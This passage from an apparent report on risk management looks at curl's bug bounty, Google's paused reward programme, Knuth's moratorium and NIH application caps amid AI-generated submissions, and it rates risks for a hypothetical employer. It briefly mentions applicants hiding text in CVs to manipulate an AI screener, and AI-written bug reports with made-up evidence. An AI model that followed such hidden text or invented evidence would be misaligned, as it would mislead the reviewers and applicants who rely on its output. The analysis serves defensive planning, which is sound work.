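Suppose each report takes three hours to check and 15 percent of reports describe a real security flaw. Reviewers then spend 300 hours checking a hundred reports and find 15 flaws, which is 20 hours per flaw. If only 5 percent of reports describe a real flaw, reviewers find five in the same 300 hours, or one every 60 hours.

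The total workload also depends on how many reports arrive. In *The pressure*, Stenberg put the spring 2026 rate at more than one a day, double the 2025 rate and four to five times the 2024 rate. The table combines rounded versions of curl's figures with the assumed three hours per report.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports per month | 7 | 15 | 30 |
| Share that are real flaws | 15 percent | 5 percent | 15 percent |
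| Real flaws per month | about 1 | 0.75 | 4.5 |
| Review hours per real flaw | 20 | 60 | 20 |
| Review hours per month | 21 | 45 | 90 |

Each real flaw took no more review in 2026 than in 2024, but the software's maintainers had over four times as much reviewing to do. They also have to fix each real flaw, work out when it entered the code and publish a warning. If that takes another ten hours per flaw, their total monthly work rises from about 53 hours in 2025 to 135 in 2026. Maintainers can therefore have more work from accurate reports than they had from false ones.

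### The rise and end of curl's bounty

Phones, cars, televisions and many other devices use curl to transfer data over the internet, and Stenberg estimates that it has about 30 billion installations. In April 2019, the project began a bug bounty, which paid people who reported real security flaws through the website HackerOne. By the time the bounty closed, Stenberg counted 87 confirmed flaws and more than $100,000 in payments, or roughly $1,150 per flaw.

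A payment of that size could reward carelessness once AI could write the reports. Suppose a skilled researcher spends 20 hours on a report that has a 15 percent chance of earning $1,150. The researcher averages less than $9 an hour. Someone else has a chatbot spend ten minutes writing a report that has a 1 percent chance of being right, and averages $69 an hour.

During 2025, the share of reports that curl confirmed fell from above 15 percent to below 5 percent. Stenberg's talk describes one report that named a nonexistent function and included made-up evidence of a crash. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes the project's conclusion that a bounty gives people "too strong incentives to find and make up" problems.

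Payments ended on 31 January 2026. At the same time, the project moved its security reports from HackerOne to GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Fewer reports were arriving by the time of Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026*, a weekly email, although some false ones had already reached the new inbox. Someone had also, without being paid, reported a real flaw that had been in the code for over two decades.

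GitHub didn't suit the maintainers because it emailed the full text of confidential reports and didn't let them label the AI-written ones or publish the ones they rejected. They returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without paying for reports, as Stenberg explained in *curl security moves again* (2026).

In April, Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) described how false reports had stopped being a problem and the share of confirmed flaws had returned to 15 to 16 percent. But reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and nearly all of them showed signs of AI. Stenberg, who normally works 50 hours a week, was soon spending almost every day on them.

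### A month without reports

The maintainers then stopped accepting security reports from 1 July to 3 August (Stenberg, *curl summer of bliss*, 2026). Only customers with paid support contracts could still report problems during that time.

Stenberg later called it possibly the project's best decision in a long while, in *What the bliss taught us* (2026). The maintainers rested, reviewed proposed features and improved the documentation. One person sent a report to Stenberg's private address, and Stenberg ignored it. No emergency came up, and no worried company bought a support contract to keep access. Stenberg could not yet tell whether attackers had benefited, and expected many duplicates among the reports people had saved up.

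On 15 September, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic reported a more serious flaw, which in rare conditions let a malicious server make curl run the attacker's code. Stenberg writes in *Scrutinize our assessments* that the maintainers confirmed it within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. If the report had come on 1 July, it would have waited almost five weeks.

The project had published its previous flaw of that severity in October 2023. If such a flaw is reported once every three years, a one-month pause has about a 3 percent chance of delaying a report. The rate may be higher now that AI tools find more flaws, and attackers can use the same tools. A delay does harm only if an attacker also finds the flaw, and Stenberg thought a successful attack using the more recent flaw was unlikely.

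By October, the maintainers were overloaded again. Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that false reports had been practically gone since spring, and that AI had played some part in all of the hundreds of reports received in recent months. Stenberg refuses to ignore these recent reports because many describe real problems that would leave users exposed.

Since 26 October, the project has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them. Over 90 percent of reports in recent years fell below high severity, so this could spread much of the work among more people. It also gives attackers slightly longer to use a flaw before users get the fix.

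### What ending the payments achieved

False reports to curl dropped off soon after the project stopped paying for valid ones. But the project also changed its reporting platform twice, and AI tools improved in the same months, so nobody can credit the recovery to any one of these changes alone. Separating their effects would take the methods described in the section on checking forecasts.

The change of platform is the least likely explanation, because false reports didn't come back when curl returned to HackerOne. The move away may still explain part of the quiet February, since people needed time to find the new address, as Stenberg suggested.

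Better AI tools probably explain much of the change. Stenberg asked on social media whether other projects had seen it too, and people from more than two dozen, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, said they had. These projects are unlikely to have all just ended a bounty. But the poll was informal, and people who had noticed no change had less reason to reply.

Money probably mattered as well. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* says that submissions to Bugcrowd, which runs paid bounties for other companies, more than quadrupled over three weeks in March, and that most were false or low-quality. In April, the software company Nextcloud paused its bounty because of low-quality reports. So some paid programmes were still receiving bad reports when curl was receiving good ones for free. These programmes cover different software, so the comparison is only suggestive.

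Some people also want recognition, and a project can't easily change that by ending payments. A confirmed security flaw usually gets a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalogue, and having found such a flaw may help someone's reputation. When curl refused to give a minor bug a CVE number, one person appealed, and the dispute lasted from February to June.

Curl does not seem to have lost many real reports by ending its bounty. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg counted 81 confirmed flaws so far in 2026, compared with 87 from the almost seven years when curl paid for them. AI had made flaws so easy to find that people reported them unpaid. A project whose flaws still take weeks of skilled work to find could lose more reports if it ended its bounty.

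Removing a reward therefore looks worth trying when most of the bad submissions come from people who want the money, because it takes little effort and an organisation can reverse it. It doesn't solve curl's current problem, which is too many accurate submissions.

### Google and the meaning of "not valid"

Google's Open Source Software Vulnerability Reward Program began in August 2022 and covers software such as the programming language Go. Rewards ranged from $100 to $31,337 (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*).

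Before closing anything, Google tried stricter rules in March 2026, demanding stronger proof for some reports and no longer paying for some less serious flaws. Some AI-written reports contained hallucinated explanations of how an attack would work, as Keverenge describes in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (2026). Others described real coding mistakes in places where they could do little or no harm.

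This wasn't enough, and on 1 October Google stopped accepting reports of flaws in the products themselves. It cited a large rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). People can still report supply-chain problems, such as ways to tamper with the code before it reaches users. Google plans to give an update in early 2027.

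Google's explanation seems to conflict with Stenberg's statement, three weeks later, that false reports were practically gone. Bounties may explain the difference, since Google was still paying them and curl wasn't. Google and curl may also be counting reports differently.

In November, the curl project received a single email listing 45 claimed flaws from Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that uses AI to search open-source code. The project had asked to join the service. The maintainers reached these verdicts.

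| Verdict | Claims |
|---|---|
| Security flaw | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The last claim recommended a change that would have created the flaw it warned about. A programme that pays only for security flaws would reject 40 of the 45 claims (89 percent) as invalid, although 41 of the 45 (91 percent) pointed to a real problem in the code. The maintainers had recently become stricter about what counts as a flaw, which lowered the number they confirmed.

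Google may be rejecting many reports of this kind, along with some that are made up. Its statement doesn't give the proportions, which affect the choice of remedy. Requiring proof that a bug exists will stop invented reports but let through accurate ones about harmless bugs.

Google now directs people to its other reward programmes, including one that pays for security improvements to open-source projects. Paying for a good fix instead of a report moves some of the work back to the submitter. Someone still has to check the fix, and Stenberg found that the patches suggested by the OSS Scanner usually needed more human work.

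### Knuth and the repeated errors

Donald Knuth, who wrote *The Art of Computer Programming*, has invited readers to report errors for more than fifty years. The first person to find certain errors receives a credit of $2.56 at an imaginary bank, according to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #7* (2026).

Knuth will not look at error reports sent after 25 November until an updated list of known errors is available for the book in question (*Moratorium*, 2026). In a random sample of recent reports, the vast majority repeated errors that other readers had already sent. Knuth insists on checking everything personally, and wrote that "the amount of available time is now less than zero".

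Repeat reports waste time even when they are all correct, and many readers running similar AI tools on the same book will tend to find the same mistakes. If Knuth received 100 reports, 90 of them repeats, and each took half an hour to review, he would spend 50 hours to learn of ten new errors, or five hours per error.

Removing the reward would achieve little here, since $2.56 is hardly worth the effort and a repeat report earns nothing. The updated lists should help more, because readers can check them before they write. Duplicates are also a problem for curl, but publishing a list of a project's serious unfixed flaws would help attackers.

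### Who bears the cost

The people who send reports do almost none of the work of checking them. Closing intake protects reviewers from too many reports, but it shifts the risk to people who didn't cause the problem.

| | Who did the checking | Who may lose when intake closes |
|---|---|---|
| curl, July 2026 | A small team of maintainers | Users without a support contract, if a serious flaw waits |
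| Google, from October 2026 | Google's engineers and open-source maintainers | Users of its open-source software, and researchers who found real flaws |
| Knuth, from November 2026 | Knuth | Readers who rely on text with an uncorrected error |

Unlike Google, most open-source projects can't hire more reviewers. Stenberg has had little success persuading the companies that use curl to pay for more developers. SecurityWeek reports that the Internet Bug Bounty, another reward programme, has also paused new reports because of AI-assisted research, so researchers have fewer places to be paid for careful work.

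Some of the lost reports would have been valuable. Knuth's *Recent News* (2026) describes a serious bug in a program put online in about 2001 to teach programming ideas. The bug remained until a reader found it with the help of Anthropic's Claude and sent a fix. Knuth has also asked readers to check a list of difficult exercises in which nobody has yet reported an error. AI might be well suited to checking them, but anyone who finds a mistake now has to wait.

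The invented employer faces a similar imbalance. Its model can score 20,000 applications almost as easily as 10,000, but people check whether the model is working. Suppose recruiters reread 5 percent of the rejected applications, at ten minutes each. If 500 applicants get interviews, this takes about 79 hours a year with 10,000 applicants and about 163 with 20,000. A busy team will be tempted to check a smaller share at the same time as the extra applications make mistakes harder to notice.

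The employer can't remove the reward, because the reward is the job. It could close the advert once 10,000 people have applied, but that would favour the fastest applicants, who are likely to be using AI. Research funders and publishers have instead tried limiting each person's applications or charging for papers, which the section on rate limits, quotas and fees examines.

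## Rating likelihood and severity

The employer's list has grown to about ten entries, from hidden text in CVs to fraudsters posing as the company. The employer can't deal with all of them before launch, so it has to decide which matter most. The usual way is to rate each entry for likelihood and severity, which is close to what Article 9 of the EU AI Act will require of providers.

### What the frameworks ask for

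The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. Map 5.1 of NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) asks organisations to document the "likelihood and magnitude of each identified impact", including beneficial impacts. The evidence can come from expected use, past uses of similar systems, public incident reports and feedback from outsiders. The hireEZ count of hidden text is evidence about a similar system.

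*Framing Risk* (2023) explains that NIST's framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", which leaves each organisation to decide how much risk it is ready to bear. The document also acknowledges that experts have not agreed on how to measure AI risks, and recommends comparing a system with the human work it replaces. If recruiters reading 10,000 CVs would have given 50 interviews to the wrong people, a screener that makes 30 such mistakes is an improvement. NIST is now revising the framework.

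The employer should choose its tolerance before doing any calculations, or it will be tempted to accept whatever number it gets. Suppose it decides to tolerate gaming that misallocates at most 10 of its 500 interviews a year.

ISO/IEC 42005:2025 gives guidance on assessing how AI systems and their "foreseeable applications" may affect individuals, groups or society (ISO, 2025). It covers how to do an assessment, when in a system's life to do it, and what to document. ISO intends it for organisations of any size that develop, provide or use AI. Because the standard is guidance, each organisation still has to decide how much harm is acceptable.

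### A five-point scale for each

"Likely" can mean once a week to one person and once a decade to another, so each likelihood score needs a frequency.

| Likelihood | How often it happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Less than once in ten years |
| 2 | At least once in ten years, but less than once a year |
| 3 | 1 to 9 times a year |
| 4 | 10 to 99 times a year |
| 5 | 100 times a year or more |

For severity, the employer can start with a score for the depth of the harm:

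- 1 for an inconvenience, such as filling in a form again;
- 2 for a lost opportunity, or a loss of money that the person can absorb;
- 3 for serious harm to someone's health, income or legal rights.

It then adds one point if a single occurrence affects more than 100 people, and another if nobody can undo the harm. A death always scores 5. The ratings below are guesses, made before any mitigation.

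| Entry | Likelihood | Severity | Reason for the severity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| An applicant wins an interview with hidden text | 4 | 3 | Someone loses an interview, and the job has gone by the time anyone notices |
| A recruiter rewords the job description for a friend | 3 | 3 | The same |
| A manager screens out pregnant applicants | 2 | 4 | Breach of legal rights, and the job has gone |
| Fraudsters posing as the employer charge hundreds of applicants a fee | 2 | 4 | A modest loss for each person, but many people, and they rarely get the money back |

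The team has to agree on what counts as one occurrence, because that choice changes the likelihood and severity scores even when the problem stays the same. If the team counts each CV that succeeds through hidden text, the problem is frequent and affects one person at a time. If it instead counts a whole year of such CVs as one event, the problem happens once a year and affects dozens of people.

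A scale also has to fit its setting. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 kinds of AI risk on five levels, from negligible to catastrophic. A financial loss had to reach $1 million to count as "substantial", the middle level, and $100 billion to count as catastrophic. Almost everything on the employer's list would fall into the bottom two levels of that scale. "Severe" losses stopped at $10 billion, so the scale also had no level for a $50 billion loss.

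### Multiplying the scores

Failure mode and effects analysis adds a third score, for how hard a failure is to detect. Aerospace and car companies use the method widely, and hospitals have used it since the early 1990s. A team maps out a process, lists what could go wrong at each step, and usually scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. It multiplies the three scores to get a "risk priority number" and works on the failures with the highest numbers first.

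The third score is useful for gaming and misuse. A recruiter's favour to a friend may go unnoticed for years, while someone would soon report a fake interview that ends in a demand for money.

Multiplying the ratings can give a serious harm the same priority as a minor one. Suppose the team rates the risk that the manager screens out pregnant applicants at 9 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 5 for detection. It rates the risk that applicants apply twice under slightly different details at 3, 6 and 5. Both products are 90, although the first risk is unlawful discrimination and the second is a nuisance.

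The scores rank effects without measuring how far apart they are. On the employer's likelihood scale, an effect at the bottom of level 4 happens a hundred times as often as one at the bottom of level 2, but multiplying the likelihood and severity scores treats it as only twice as frequent. If every step on both scales meant a tenfold increase, the team could add the scores and the total would roughly track the expected harm, but few severity scales are that regular.

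*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) describes more oddities. Only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 can occur, and the two highest are 1,000 and 900. Raising severity from 3 to 4 adds 64 points if the other two scores are both 8. Raising it from 8 to 9 adds only 24 if the others are 3 and 8, although this change may mean a death instead of an injury.

They also compared two hospital teams' analyses of the use of two antibiotics with three years of incident reports. The teams had foreseen the type of failure in 13 of the 22 relevant incidents. Seven of the nine they missed were omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure. The teams expected most of the failures they predicted to happen at least once a month, while staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them about once a year. Staff don't report everything, so the teams' estimates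 of frequency may be more accurate than they look, but underreporting doesn't excuse the teams for overlooking omitted doses.

A newer version of the method, Action Priority, sorts failures into categories instead of multiplying their three scores. *Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA* reports that when several institutions tried both methods on a radiotherapy process, Action Priority took less time and the same failures came out as the most serious under both. This agreement is weak evidence that either method is right, because both start from the same scores.

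### Cox's criticism of risk matrices

Many organisations use a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other, whose cells hold ratings such as "medium" or "high". The risk analyst Tony Cox criticised these grids in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). Julian Talbot (2018), a practitioner who defends risk matrices, summarises the objections: a matrix can correctly compare only a small fraction of pairs of hazards, it can give very different risks the same rating, and it can rate a smaller risk above a larger one.

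*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats an example of Cox's about two fuel leaks. One spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Under an American military standard, both would arguably get the top score for frequency. The small spills count as negligible in severity, so the first leak is rated a medium risk and the second a high one. But the first leak spills 840 ounces a week, or 52.5 pounds, which is more than five times as much fuel as the second.

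The same thing can happen to the employer. Suppose, for simplicity, that it scores severity by cost alone, giving a 2 to incidents that cost $100 to $999 and a 3 to those that cost $1,000 to $9,999.

| | Times a year | Cost each time | Likelihood × severity | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants pad their CVs | 90 | $900 | 4 × 2 = 8 | $81,000 |
| A recruiter helps a friend | 1 | $1,000 | 3 × 3 = 9 | $1,000 |

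The matrix puts the recruiter first, although the padded CVs cost 81 times as much. These errors are most common when frequent effects are mild and rare ones are severe. One score is then high when the other is low, so the products are close together, and the order can depend on where each effect falls within its band. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that works through Cox's proof, notes that in this situation a random ranking can be better than the matrix. The employer's list is much like this, with common, mild gaming at one end and rare, serious discrimination at the other.

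One argument for coarse ratings is that they still separate the urgent from the trivial and leave a record of what people thought at the time. *DisaBench* (2026) provides some support for this. Four people rated prompts about disability for harm, and although they differed on how severe individual prompts were, they ranked the categories of harm almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, similarly argue that two models can disagree about the size of a risk and still usefully agree on which safeguard would help most.

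This answers only part of Cox's criticism, because people can agree on the wrong order. With fixed bands, the employer can be sure that one effect is worse than another only if it scores higher on both scales. Hidden text (4 and 3) scores higher than the pregnancy search (2 and 4) on one scale but lower on the other, so the employer has to estimate actual numbers or treat both as priorities.

Talbot accepts that matrices can mislead when the people using them are inexperienced, biased or pursuing an agenda. If the employer allows a launch only when likelihood times severity is below 10 for every risk, a manager who wants to launch on Friday has a reason to change a 4 to a 3. The rating is then a proxy that someone can game, like the screener's own score. Writing a reason beside each score makes it harder to do this unnoticed.

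### Why gaming is harder to rate than an accident

The frequency of gaming depends on what people know and want, so it can change without any change to the software. A hard disk's failure rate, by contrast, does not depend on whether anyone would profit from the failure.

How likely someone is to game a system depends on the reward, since a job that pays twice as much justifies more effort. The number of other people gaming it can lower or raise that likelihood. In the ranking experiment by Baxi and colleagues, the advantage of an added sentence disappeared once most candidates used one. But when others push up the cut-off, honest applicants who used to clear it have a reason to start gaming too.

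Safeguards also change how likely each kind of misuse is. A detector for hidden text may lead some applicants to stop and others to put the same keywords where a recruiter can see them. The likelihood score for hidden text then falls, but the score for padded CVs should rise, which a team will miss if it rates each entry separately.

Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, note that quantitative models of AI risk usually describe a single moment, although attackers and defenders both adapt. Most models also assume that their inputs are independent. Dropping that assumption takes much more work, because a model with five inputs has ten pairs that might be related, and one with ten inputs has 45. To account for adaptation, a modeller can build people's responses into the model, simulate individuals one by one, or keep the model simple and redo it often. A small recruiting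 team can probably manage only the last of these.

### The employer's expected number

In Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks is the product of four things: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. The employer can estimate the effect of gaming in much the same way. Assume that:

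- it receives 10,000 applications a year for 500 interviews;
- 1 percent of applicants game their CVs, about the rate of hidden text in the hireEZ data;
- 30 percent of gamed CVs win an interview that the applicant would not otherwise have got;
- each of these interviews would otherwise have gone to one other person.

The expected number of misallocated interviews is 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.30 = 30, or 6 percent of the total. If one interview in ten leads to a job, about three jobs a year go to a different person.

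The 1 percent figure comes from other employers' applicants and covers only hidden text. The 30 percent figure is a guess. The table shows how much the answer depends on these two figures.

| Share of CVs gamed | 10 percent succeed | 30 percent succeed | 50 percent succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 percent | 5 | 15 | 25 |
| 1 percent | 10 | 30 | 50 |
| 5 percent | 50 | 150 | 250 |

The range is 5 to 250 interviews, and 250 is half of the total. The top figure is probably too high because the inputs are not independent. If 500 people tried to game their way into 500 places, they would compete with each other and fewer would succeed.

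The employer can narrow the range before launch by adding hidden keywords to a few hundred old CVs, running the ranking again and counting how many cross the cut-off. Old CVs are good enough because this tests only the software. If 10 percent crossed, the central estimate would fall from 30 to 10, which is exactly the employer's tolerance.

### Before and after mitigation, and over time

Now suppose the employer buys a detector that catches 80 percent of gamed CVs. Assume that the CVs it catches gain nothing, the ones it misses succeed as often as before, and it never flags an honest applicant.

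| Share of CVs gamed | Misallocated interviews without the detector | With the detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 30 | 6 |
| 5 percent | 150 | 30 |

If gaming rises from 1 to 5 percent in the year the employer installs the detector, 30 interviews are misallocated, as many as the year before. The detector prevents another 120 a year, but a manager who compares the two years may conclude that it does nothing and cancel it. The employer can see the detector's effect only by estimating the number of misallocated interviews with and without it for the same period.

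The number of misallocated interviews is sensitive to the catch rate. If 5 percent of CVs are gamed, a detector that catches 60 percent of those leaves 60 misallocated interviews, and one that catches 90 percent leaves 15. Catching half of the gamed CVs offsets a doubling of gaming, catching 80 percent a fivefold rise, and catching 90 percent a tenfold rise.

NIST calls the risk that remains after mitigation "residual risk", and wants providers to document it so that users know what they are accepting. Saeri and colleagues asked their experts to rate risks with and without mitigation. With "pragmatic" mitigation, the average severity rating fell for every risk, by between 0.36 and 0.53 points on the five-point scale. However, the experts had only a one-sentence description of that mitigation, so they may have imagined quite different policies. The employer can avoid this problem by naming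 the safeguard, as in "with the detector running on every CV and a recruiter checking each flag".

Ratings should also be dated, because the rate of gaming can change. At launch, with 1 percent of CVs gamed, the detector keeps the number at 6. The number stays within the employer's tolerance of 10 until gaming reaches about 1.7 percent. The employer could therefore launch with the detector alone and decide in advance what to add if gaming passes that level. Gaming may not rise steadily, since the share of CVs with hidden text in hireEZ's employer databases rose in 2024 and then fell.

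Effects on staff tend to start small. Recruiters will probably read plenty of low-ranked CVs in the first month, when they don't yet trust the new screener. Separate likelihood ratings, such as 1 at launch and 4 two years later, are more useful than an average because they show when to check for the effect.

### How far raters agree

Several studies have measured how closely people's harm ratings agree. As with the Farsight raters, a score of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

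| Who rated what | Agreement |
|---|---|
| 17 people, harmfulness of AI answers | 0.80 |
| Four people, severity of harm in prompts about disability | 0.43 to 0.56 |
| Seven people, likelihood and severity of harms listed in the Farsight study | 0.14 and 0.09 |
| Three psychiatrists, likelihood and severity of harm from AI answers about mental health | −0.01 and 0.00 |

The top row comes from *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025). The psychiatrists in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) rated 360 answers on five-point scales with written descriptions of each level, after a 90-minute group practice session. They disagreed most on answers about hallucinations, suicide and self-harm.

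The psychiatrists' result is a little less bad than it looks, because their scores across all the factors were typically only about half a point from the average of the three. When most answers get similar scores, small differences between raters can exceed the differences between answers. But interviews showed that the psychiatrists also had different ideas of a good answer, which more practice with the scale would not settle. One cared mainly about avoiding direct harm, another about whether the person would go on to seek help, and the third about cultural context.

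People may not judge likelihood and severity separately, even when they score them on two scales. In the same study, the psychiatrists' scores for likelihood and severity had a correlation of 0.91, so they seem to have been scoring one overall impression of danger twice. The employer can reduce this problem by having the team score likelihood for the whole list first, and severity on another day.

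Raters agreed most when they judged how harmful an answer was, and much less when they judged what might follow from it. The studies differ in too many ways to prove that the type of judgment explains the gap, but the radiotherapy comparison is consistent with that explanation, because scores varied less after the physicists had rewritten each failure as a concrete scenario. In another radiotherapy study, *Failure modes and effects analysis for surface‐guided DIBH breast radiotherapy*, two groups scored the same failures, and only 5 percent of their risk priority numbers differed by a statistically significant amount. The employer's specific, one-sentence entries should therefore help its raters.

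Scores from different organisations may not be comparable. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* found that studies used different scales and definitions, and advises against analysing their published scores together. An employer that borrows another company's list of risks should rate the risks itself.

### How well experts forecast

Raters who agree can still be wrong about the future. In 2022, 169 people made predictions in a forecasting tournament. Some were specialists and others were "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 questions with known answers. Both did better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one assuming that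 nothing would change and the other extending the current trend.

The specialists and the superforecasters both underestimated AI. The specialists had given an 8.6 percent probability, and the superforecasters 2.3 percent, to an AI system reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. An employer that rules out a kind of gaming because today's chatbots can't do it may be making the same mistake.

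Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal. The employer can do the same with little effort. Each person writes down a forecast alone, starting from the current rate and its trend, and the team uses the median. The team should also keep the individual forecasts, since a wide spread shows where evidence is missing.

Saeri and colleagues went further and showed their experts each other's ratings and reasons over three rounds. The experts still disagreed sharply about the chance of catastrophic outcomes. Discussion can clear up misunderstandings, but there is no base rate for something that has never happened. Jackson and colleagues make a similar point about quantitative models, which nobody can check against catastrophes that haven't happened. They warn that extra detail can give a false sense of accuracy when the data are poor. The employer is better placed to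 rate gaming, because gaming happens every year and the employer can count cases.

Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate the inputs to one of their models. The experts differed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. One expert's figure for attackers helped by AI was a third of the starting figure for attackers without it. Language models playing experts gave probabilities within 6 percent of the human estimates on average, but quantities up to 70 percent lower. These comparisons measure how closely the language models matched the experts, not whether either was right. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet.

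The quantity in the employer's sum is the number of people who will game their CVs. It also has the widest range in the table, tenfold against fivefold for the success rate. If the employer can investigate only one of its assumptions after launch, it should count the gamed CVs.

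## Rate limits, quotas and fees

Once the employer has rated its list, it can choose mitigations. One of the cheapest is a rate limit, a cap on how many requests or submissions one account or person may make in a given time. It doesn't require anyone to judge whether a submission is honest, so it also restricts honest people who send a lot.

### The token bucket

Software often enforces rate limits with a token bucket. Each account has an imaginary bucket that holds up to a fixed number of tokens. Every request uses one token, and the software refuses requests when the bucket is empty. New tokens arrive at a steady rate until the bucket is full. Anthropic uses this method for developers who connect their own software to its Claude models.

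Suppose the bucket holds five tokens and gains one a minute.

| Time | Tokens available | Requests | Accepted | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 9:01 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 9:02 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 9:10 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Eight minutes pass before the last row, but the bucket has room for only five tokens, so the other three are lost. If a bucket holds B tokens and gains r tokens a minute, an account can make at most B + rt requests in t minutes, which here is 65 in an hour. B sets the largest burst the system will accept, and r sets the long-run rate.

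A quota limits the total number of submissions in a period, such as six applications a year. The full allowance resets at the start of each period, so someone can send six applications in December and six more in January. With a fee, people can make any number of submissions but must pay for each one.

### When a cap reduces the total

A cap works when a few accounts send most of the volume and their owners can't easily open more. Suppose the CV-advice firm sends the employer 200 fake applications from one account. A limit of three per account would stop 197 of them. If the firm can open 67 accounts, the limit stops none, so caps often need the identity checks described in the section on access controls.

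An organisation can estimate in advance how many submissions a cap would remove by grouping last year's submissions by sender and adding up those above the proposed cap. The total is roughly an upper limit, since some people will find a way around the cap.

### The NIH's cap of six

From the 25 September 2025 deadline, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, would accept only six applications per calendar year from each principal investigator, the scientist who leads a project. Resubmissions of rejected proposals count towards the six, but training and conference grants don't. In notice NOT-OD-25-132, NIH (2025) cited evidence that AI tools had enabled investigators to submit more than 40 applications in a single round, but didn't give the number of investigators involved. NIH also stopped considering applications that AI had substantially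 developed.

Only 1.3 percent of applicants submitted more than six applications in 2024, according to NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025). NIH gave this figure to show that the cap would affect few people, but it also suggests that the cap could not reduce the number of applications by much.

Suppose 13 out of 1,000 investigators send 20 applications each and the other 987 send two. AI then leads the 987 to send three.

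| | Without a cap | With a cap of six |
|---|---|---|
| The 987 send two each | 2,234 | 2,052 |
| The 987 send three each | 3,221 | 3,039 |

The cap removes 182 applications, or 8 percent of the original total, but everyone else sends 987 more, so the total rises by 36 percent. Fewer than one in five of those extra applications would be enough to cancel the cap's effect. Banning the 13 people who applied most would have removed only 12 percent of the original total.

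A cap of two would hold the total at 2,000, but it would also block a third of the applications that ordinary investigators now want to send.

The figure of 20 applications each gives a high estimate of the cap's effect. If the 13 investigators had sent eight each, a cap of six would have removed 26 of the 2,078 applications, or about 1 percent.

### Application numbers in 2026

NIH reviews applications in three rounds a year. The May 2026 round had a record 33,640 applications, according to NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026). By September, the January 2027 round already had more than 35,000, with the deadlines for small-business grants still to come.

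The May 2026 round can be compared only roughly with the years before the cap. Jacobson (2026), in *Recent Developments in NIH Peer Review*, reports that NIH's central review office handled 66,697 applications in 2024, about 77 percent of the total, which implies a total of about 87,000. But Jacobson also says that the office gained about 30,000 applications a year when it took over the rest of the reviewing, which implies a total of about 97,000. An average round in 2024 therefore had between 29,000 and 32,000 applications, and the May 2026 round was roughly 4 to 17 percent larger.

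The cap may still have prevented some applications; nobody knows how many NIH would have received without it. Scientists also had reasons unrelated to AI to apply more often. The number of grants fell in the 2025 financial year and again in 2026, according to the Association of American Medical Colleges' *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026).

The NIH success rate fell from about 20 percent to about 13 percent in 2025, according to the blog post *NIH grant review when selection for funding is based on vibes* (DrugMonkey, 2026). One cause was that NIH paid several years of funding up front for more projects, which left less money for new ones. The next year, investigators resubmitted many good proposals that had missed out. An investigator needs five applications on average to win one grant at a 20 percent success rate, but nearly eight at 13 percent, which is more than the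 cap allows in a year.

Other funders have seen applications rise too. Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* quotes Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon, who studied the increase and wrote that it was "not yet possible to pinpoint exactly" how it was linked to AI use. They expect that reviewers may soon face so many good applications that their choices become largely arbitrary. A cap aimed at mass-produced bad applications would do little to solve this problem.

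NIH has responded by rationing its reviewers' time. Its panels now discuss 30 to 35 percent of applications in most meetings, compared with about half before. NIH did this to clear the backlog from a 43-day government shutdown, then kept the change because of the number of applications. In a round of 35,000 applications, panels discuss about 6,000 fewer. Applications in the middle third can still win funding and still get written comments from three reviewers, but the panel no longer discusses them.

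### How people adapt to a cap, and who gets hurt

Scientists can get around a per-person limit on applications by putting a colleague in charge of some of them, though they can't easily invent a colleague. UC Davis' *NIH Update* advises researchers who are near the limit to consider carefully whom they name as an investigator on each proposal. This is sensible advice for an honest team, but a laboratory could use the same approach to send 20 applications under four names, leaving reviewers with just as much to read.

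The cap can hurt scientists who collaborate widely, because an application with several principal investigators counts towards each investigator's limit. A senior scientist who has one application left may refuse to join a junior colleague's project.

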